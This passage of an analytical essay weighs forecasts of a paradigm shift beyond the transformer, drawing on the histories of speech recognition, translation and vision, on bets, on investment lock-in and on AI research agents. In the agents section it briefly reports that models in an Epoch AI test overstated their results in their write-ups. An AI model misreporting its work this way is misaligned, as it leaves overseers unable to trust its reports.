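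Byrnes expects the objection that someone would already have found such a method. He concedes that late breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is huge, but gives examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs are hard to find but look simple afterwards, and that the same could be true of a better learning algorithm.

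The histories partly support the fourth premise. Very small teams can make the first breakthrough, and the papers on AlexNet and on translation with two recurrent networks each had three authors. But the first results were far from the best the method could achieve. The winning ImageNet error fell another sevenfold in the five years after AlexNet, as dozens of teams worked on the problem. According to a reader who quotes him in the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would need less of this work, because about 100,000 neuroscience papers already describe the brain's remaining tricks and researchers could copy them quickly once they understood the main idea.

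Other replies give reasons to expect a new method earlier or later than Byrnes does. One reader estimates that a training run of roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many more groups could then afford to experiment at that scale, just as cheap GPUs let small groups experiment with neural networks around 2010. But the reader doubts that this alone justifies more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Another reader notes that several rival designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same limit. A third answers that the limit may come from the general approach these designs share, in which case a very different method could avoid it.

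### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task that people can. The survey predates the results of 2026, and its results don't show whether respondents thought language models need a new component or need to be replaced.

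Some people conclude from such doubts that AGI is far off. Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old at the time, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

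The three histories allow a rough check of this rule. Hidden Markov systems had dominated speech recognition since about 1990, phrase-based translation dates from about 2003, and hand-designed features such as SIFT date from about 2000. Nine years into each period, the rule would have given a 50% chance of replacement within nine more years. Replacement actually took 15 more years in speech, five in translation and four in vision. The rule would have given chances of 63%, 36% and 31% for replacement by those dates, so its forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. The check is biased, though, because it includes only methods that researchers eventually replaced.

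Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the largest companies now have the necessary computers. While language models keep improving, he says, those companies won't risk much on alternatives. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, find one that worked, and continue from about where language models had stopped. On this argument, the best forecast is to extend the current trend.

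The last part of this argument is the weakest. If companies ignore alternatives until progress stalls, a neglected method can keep improving unmeasured as compute gets cheaper. It could then start well above the level where language models stopped. The estimate of a few months is also optimistic. Speech researchers had a list of alternatives when neural networks lost the 1998 broadcast news contest, and they took eleven years to find a version that reached parity. Today's companies could run the experiments much faster, but they would still have to know which ones to run.

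### The 2019 forecast that deep learning might end

Forecasts based on paradigm change can also fail by predicting it too soon. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive up to November 2018. Words about logic and rules had become less common since the late 1990s, words about learning from data had become more common, and neural networks had overtaken the other learning methods in the 2010s.

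Hao then looked further back and found a different leading technique in each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, other approaches from the 1970s to the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different, which would mean the era of deep learning might soon end. The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. Robitzki reported in *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End* that enthusiasm for machine learning seemed to be dying down, although Hao's count showed neural networks still rising.

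Deep learning is more dominant in 2026 than it was in 2019. The forecast relied on a supposed ten-year cycle, based on only about six decades of evidence. Its list of each decade's dominant method reflects what was fashionable among AI researchers more than what succeeded on hard tasks. The list has Bayesian networks for the 1990s and support vector machines for the 2000s, but hidden Markov models led speech recognition throughout both decades.

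Hao's forecast was partly right about architectures, though not about deep learning as a whole. The transformer, which was already more than a year old when Hao's article appeared, replaced the LSTM networks that led translation in 2016. So the next big change happened within deep learning. Anyone who predicts a new paradigm should specify what would have to change, because a replacement for the transformer is much more likely in any given year than a replacement for neural networks.

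### The wager on 1 January 2027

Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush of Cornell that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Potts (2022) asked Rush about the bet in *Podcast episode*, when it had more than four years to run. Rush had recently reviewed how transformers had changed since 2017 and concluded that very little was different apart from their data and training. He bet against them because he hoped that someone in a small laboratory would find something new. He was interested in S4, an early state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every word with every other.

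Rush already expected to lose the bet, for reasons that closely match the theory of lock-in. Companies plan large training runs years ahead and avoid risky changes, and chip makers build for whatever already works. He thought this approach might be the fastest way to larger models in the short term but harmful in the long term.

Forecasters have mostly expected the transformer to win the wager. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasts for the transformer on a question posted by will_aldred and elifland rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% by February 2025 and 98% by November 2025, though only 19 people had made forecasts. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the same wager, stood at only 64% in April 2026.

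Part of that gap probably comes from the wording. Traders on Manifold asked whether hybrids of transformers and other designs would count. One reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only some of a model's many sub-networks, is a transformer as long as the experts are. With less than a month left, Frankle is very likely to win. The leading companies do not publish full designs, but there is no public sign that any of them has abandoned attention. The result won't show why the transformer lasted, because it would lead if it were the best design, but also if nobody could afford to test a better one fairly.

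### How locked in the field is now

Companies have invested far more in today's methods than speech or vision researchers invested in theirs. By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, equipment, energy and leases, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Companies that set out to replace the transformer get much less. Liquid AI, one of the better-funded, raised $250 million in December 2024.

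But most of the $3 trillion is not tied to the transformer, because any method that runs well on GPUs could use the same data centres. The money mainly discourages methods that need different chips. It would make a successor that suits GPUs spread much faster, because data centre owners could switch by changing their software.

A successor might also get noticed more easily than neural networks did in the 1990s. If compute for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, a team with 1% of today's largest compute budget can train roughly what the leaders trained a little over three years ago. If its method is much better, its model should beat the best models of that time by a wide margin, and anyone comparing models trained with equal compute would see this.

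The clearest case for an alternative to the transformer is the computation it needs for long texts. Attention compares each piece of text with all earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that this is a mathematical limit that better engineering cannot remove. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bets that researchers will find a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

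The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* sorts the transformer's rivals into four families and calls state space models such as Mamba the most serious. These models and the newer recurrent networks keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation. It is unclear whether such a summary can hold enough detail to match attention at finding an exact fact in a long document. In mid-2023 the essayist Gwern surveyed many proposed alternatives and found that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

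Since then, developers have increasingly combined the designs. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares models released with downloadable weights in January and February 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which uses a hybrid form of attention. In tests on billion-weight models trained with the same compute, mixtures of attention and Mamba balanced accuracy and speed better than either design alone.

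These hybrids suggest that the field can still adopt designs close to the transformer. Developers can swap some layers and keep the data, chips and training methods, much as speech researchers kept the hidden Markov model when they replaced the Gaussian mixtures. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that much of the apparent variety is shallow, because a mixture of experts repeats the same kind of sub-network many times. Hybrids of attention and Mamba are more varied, but they are still neural networks trained by backpropagation to predict text, so they are poor evidence about whether the field would notice a method as different as the one Byrnes has in mind.

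### AI research agents

AI agents that write code and run experiments might change this balance, but it is unclear in which direction. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) gives reasons for both directions. It compares science to a learning algorithm that improves by small steps and can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, as Bourlard had said of speech recognition.

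Mabrok thinks AI could help science escape lock-in to established methods. A model's training data include abandoned methods as well as successful ones, and a model has no career to protect and no years of training in one technique. It could therefore match old ideas to current problems on a scale no person could manage. The risk is that people will instead use AI mainly to work faster within existing methods, which would make those methods more productive and harder to leave. Mabrok believes most uses of AI in science are already of this kind but gives no measurements, and none of the paper's main case studies is about machine learning.

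The histories of speech and translation suggest that agents could weaken lock-in by trying thousands of combinations of existing methods with little effort. Some of the missing steps needed very little invention, such as using senones as a network's outputs, and a search like this might have saved years.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported on a harder task, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

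The result for the newer models matters more for neglected ideas, because those ideas are usually already in the literature. If an agent cannot get the full benefit of a method it has read about, its tests will make many old ideas look like failures when they are not. Poor tuning has already made neural translation look much worse on small datasets than it was. Thousands of badly tuned tests by agents could make a good method look hopeless, and there would seem to be more evidence against it than anyone had in the 1990s.

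Agents can also improve the transformer, probably more easily than they can improve a rival, because it has the clearest benchmarks and the most code to learn from. For now, they are therefore more likely to widen the tuning gap than to close it. That could change quickly as agents improve, and it would be worth repeating Epoch AI's test with an old, neglected method as the target.

### Signs that a forecaster can watch

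Forecasters can look for a few signs that a challenger is about to overtake the established method. The table shows what each sign would have revealed in the past.

| Sign | Speech recognition | Machine translation | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger gains more from extra compute or data | Tests in 1999 found shrinking gains | Clear comparison published in 2017, after the switch | Clear only with AlexNet's win in 2012 |
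| Challenger succeeds in a niche | Producing inputs for Gaussian systems from about 1999 | Rescoring translations from 2006 | Reading cheques from the mid-1990s, traffic signs in 2011 |
| Challenger fits into existing systems | Yes, it replaced one component | At first, but the winning version replaced everything | No |
| Established method has slowed | Yes, by 2010 | Phrase-based systems had, syntax-based ones less so | Probably, but the contest was only two years old |
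| Years from parity to displacement | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In theory, the most informative sign is a challenger that gains more from added compute than the established method does, because it must eventually win if the pattern continues. In practice, nobody published evidence of this in time to forecast the past changes. In speech, the 1999 scaling tests were misleading because they used a single hidden layer, and a deeper network would have done better. Forecasters would do well to ask for scaling tests of several designs at several sizes, and to treat one flat curve as weak evidence against a whole method.

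In all three fields, the new method succeeded in a niche before the field switched to it, but the gap ranged from one year to about 17. Niche success therefore suggests which method might win, but is little help in predicting when. It must also produce many false alarms, since plenty of methods work well in one niche and never spread beyond it.

How easily a new method fits into existing systems does not seem to predict how quickly it replaces the old one. Speech had the easiest replacement but took the longest to complete it, while vision teams replaced almost everything within a year. The size of the new method's lead probably mattered more. Ease of fit does affect the shape of the change, because a method that enters one component at a time spreads its gains over several smaller steps.

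A slowdown in the established method is easy to see, and one appeared to some degree in each field. But a slowdown can be a false alarm, as it was when OpenAI's pretraining scores stalled before 2026.

The evidence suggests that state space models will gradually blend with transformers. They have niches and fit into existing systems, but there is little sign that they gain more from scale than transformers do, and progress with transformers has not slowed. By the formula for a late switch, a rival whose error falls at the same rate as the transformer's would produce no jump when the field switched to it, however long it had been ignored.

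### Widening the range of a forecast

A forecaster can allow for a successor to the transformer by adding separate scenarios to a trend line. To do this, they must estimate the probability that a successor arrives and guess the size of the jump in capability.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gains over the LSTM ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on scale. If compute grows about fourfold a year, those gains equal about one and a half to four years of growth. If Altman is right that a successor would bring a similar gain, the jump would fall in the same range. It would equal fewer years of total progress, which also includes better algorithms.

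Suppose a trend line puts a milestone six years away, but there is a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer takes over in two years and immediately adds three years' worth of progress at the trend rate. The field would then be one year from the milestone and would reach it in year three. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that progress stops after two years and resumes only when researchers find a successor eight years later, so the milestone arrives in year 14. In the remaining 65% of cases, progress follows the trend.

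| Scenario | Chance | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Successor arrives early | 25% | Year 3 |
| Current trend continues | 65% | Year 6 |
| Progress stalls before a successor is ready | 10% | Year 14 |

The average is still about six years, but the forecast now runs from three years to fourteen. The 25% comes from Alexander's rule for the next three years, and the other numbers are invented. These probabilities should change with new evidence. A published test showing that a rival gains more from scale than the transformer does would raise the first, and slower progress in transformers, with no such rival known, would raise the third.

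The table leaves out the jump Byrnes expects, which would be far larger than three years. On the fairest readings, vision and translation each jumped by between two and eight years, but two cases cannot rule out a larger jump. Even if half of all paradigm changes brought a jump of more than ten years, two in a row would both fall short a quarter of the time. A forecaster who thinks Byrnes's premises have even a small chance of being true should give that scenario its own row, with a date that does not depend on the trend line.
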